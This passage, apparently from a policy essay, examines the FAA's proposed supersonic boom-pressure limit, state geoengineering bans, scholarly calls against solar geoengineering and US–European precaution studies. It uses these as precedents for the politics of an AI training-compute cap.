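The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the pressure a boom exerts at the ground, 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science puts Concorde's boom at about 0.014 pounds per square inch, which converts as follows:

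- A square foot contains 144 square inches, so Concorde's boom was about 0.014 × 144 = 2.0 pounds per square foot.
- The proposed limit is 0.11 ÷ 2.0 = 0.055 of that, or about an eighteenth.

If the FAA enforces this limit, people on the ground would keep most of the ban's protection. Popular Science objects that the agency is acting before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and noise groups were preparing to oppose the change, so part of the old alliance's cause still has support.

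The ban lasted because for decades hardly anyone had enough to gain from removing it. The computer export limit of August 2000, by contrast, lasted five months. Manufacturers were selling the restricted machines and could afford to lobby every year. A ban can therefore outlast the alliance that won it, as long as no industry develops that wants it removed. A compute cap would face powerful opponents from the start, so its supporters would have to keep defending it.

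The FAA's change also suggests how a government might end a compute cap without leaving people unprotected. Training compute, like airspeed, is a proxy for a danger that regulators can't yet measure well. If researchers learned to measure dangerous abilities directly, the government could limit those instead. It would first need a test that developers could not easily pass with an unsafe model.

### State bans on changing the weather

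Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Nobody has done this on a large scale. Cloud seeding is a much older and more local practice, in which aircraft or ground machines release a substance such as silver iodide to get more rain or snow from a cloud. Poulin notes in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* that state bills often confuse the two.

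Tennessee passed the first state ban in 2024. Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024) prohibits releasing any substance into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". It sets no minimum amount and makes no exception for research. The legislators justified the ban by arguing that the risks of large-scale geoengineering are "currently not well understood", which is the stronger form of precautionary argument. LegiScan's *TN SB2691* (2024) lists six Senate sponsors, all Republicans.

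Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Hester and Segall (2026), legal scholars who oppose such bans, call Florida's law a sweeping prohibition in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*. Violating it is a felony with fines of up to $100,000, public airports must report every month on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and residents can report suspicious activity on a state website. The law had produced no documented violations, and Florida's environmental agency had received no applications for weather modification in 68 years.

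Belief in "chemtrails" drives part of this campaign. About 10% of Americans wrongly think that the white trails behind aircraft contain deliberately sprayed chemicals. Hester and Segall acknowledge that other supporters have ordinary reasons, such as distrust of government experiments and a wish to be asked before anyone alters the weather over their farms. Shurcliff made a similar complaint about being hit over the head without permission.

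These bans are fully preemptive, and they passed where nobody had much to lose. In Wyoming, which has used cloud seeding to build up its snow, a similar bill failed 24–38 in February 2026. Wyoming Public Media's *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026) quotes a Republican opponent who saw little point in the smallest state trying to affect global geoengineering. The bill would also have cost $500,000 to enforce. But existing users of a technology don't always win. A year earlier, Wyoming legislators with similar concerns had ended cloud seeding from aircraft and cut state funding for seeding from the ground, although water managers considered it useful against drought.

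Few ban bills have become law. Hester and Segall find that legislators in 38 states introduced 133 ban bills after 2023, and that three states enacted bans, about one for every 44 bills. A determined state campaign has better odds than that, because many bills were repeat attempts in the same state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) reports that only one of 70 bills passed in the 2026 sessions.

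Companies may soon become a more definite opponent for the movement against weather modification. Hiar (2026), in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*, reports that a growing number of firms are exploring ways to limit sunlight and that The GeoFight, a conservative group, is preparing to sue some of them.

Residents of Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough were angry that a company had tested cloud seeding near Homer in the summer of 2026 without their knowledge. In October the borough required permits and public disclosure, though it could have banned the practice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). Segall, who wrote the report, had proposed a similar law, so he is not a neutral judge of how well the ordinance will work. Like Cambridge's review of genetic research, the ordinance let the activity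 continue while addressing people's complaint that nobody had consulted them.

### Scholars who want a different ban

In January 2022, a group of academics led by the political scientist Frank Biermann called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Hundreds of scholars later signed the call. They want governments to deny public funding for its development, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents on it and never deploy it. They argue that the risks are poorly understood, that no fair system exists for deciding on a global temperature, and that the prospect of a quick remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

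Biermann's group and Tennessee's legislators would both stop outdoor tests, but many supporters of the state bans doubt that emissions need cutting. The two groups could hardly belong to one coalition by Sabatier's definition, though they could still produce similar laws by working separately. Supporters of compute limits on the left and right might also find it easier to pass parallel laws in different states than to agree on one federal bill.

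Other scientists oppose the scholars, arguing that governments should know what the technology would do before they reject it. Biermann's proposal would still allow computer modeling. The two sides disagree over whether outdoor research mainly provides knowledge or makes deployment more likely. AI researchers have a similar dispute about experiments with dangerous capabilities.

### The trouble with famous precedents

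The freeze, the SST, cloning and modified crops are well known because people fought over them. Less contested cases could support the opposite conclusion. Governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, before any country had stationed them there. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Few people remember these bans, partly because either the bans worked or nobody wanted the weapons very much.

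A biased choice of cases can mislead. Suppose there are 3,000 risks, of which 50 became famous disputes between Europe and the United States, and Europe was stricter on 40 of those. Someone who studied only the famous ones would conclude that Europe is stricter 80% of the time. If Europe and the United States were each stricter on half of the other 2,950, Europe would be stricter on 40 + 1,475 = 1,515 of the 3,000, or 50.5%.

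Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand compared American and European regulation in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). Besides detailed case studies, the book draws on a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment. Researchers picked 100 at random and judged whether the United States or Europe regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

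They found no significant difference on average over the whole period. European rules became somewhat stricter relative to American ones after about 1990, but for most risks the relative position didn't change. In the case studies, Europe was more cautious about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about fine particles in the air and about blood donors who might carry the human form of BSE. The book also treats the American response to terrorism after 2001 as a form of precaution.

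This last case is the most relevant to AI chips because it shows that a country that seems relaxed about technology can accept strict and expensive precautions when it thinks an enemy is involved. Congressional votes on chip exports follow this pattern, while no limit on domestic training has come close to passing.

The political scientist David Vogel reached a more dramatic conclusion in *The Politics of Precaution*, published in 2012. He argued that the United States adopted the stricter rules on many health and environmental risks from about 1960 to 1990, and that Europe did so afterwards. He gave three reasons for the reversal:

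- Europeans demanded more protection after failures such as BSE, while Americans became less alarmed about new risks.
- American politicians divided by party. Republicans had helped pass the environmental laws of the 1970s but later opposed new ones, while in Europe parties of the center-right often supported them.
- American courts and officials increasingly required scientific evidence of risk and a comparison of costs and benefits. The European Union wrote the precautionary principle into its treaties and let governments act on weaker evidence.

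The end of the SST fits Vogel's early period, and Europe's halt on genetically modified crops fits the later one. But Vogel chose prominent disputes, so his cases can't show how governments regulated the average risk, and the random sample suggests that "changed places" is too strong for regulation as a whole. The two books are compatible if the reversal happened mainly in disputes that the public followed.

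A compute cap would be one of those disputes, so Vogel's cases may predict its politics better than the average of 100 mostly obscure risks. His account implies that an American cap would need substantial Republican support. Many Republican voters support data center restrictions, but the national moratorium bill has no Republican sponsor. The random sample compares two places, so it can't show how often either one acted before any harm appeared, or how many proposals both turned down.
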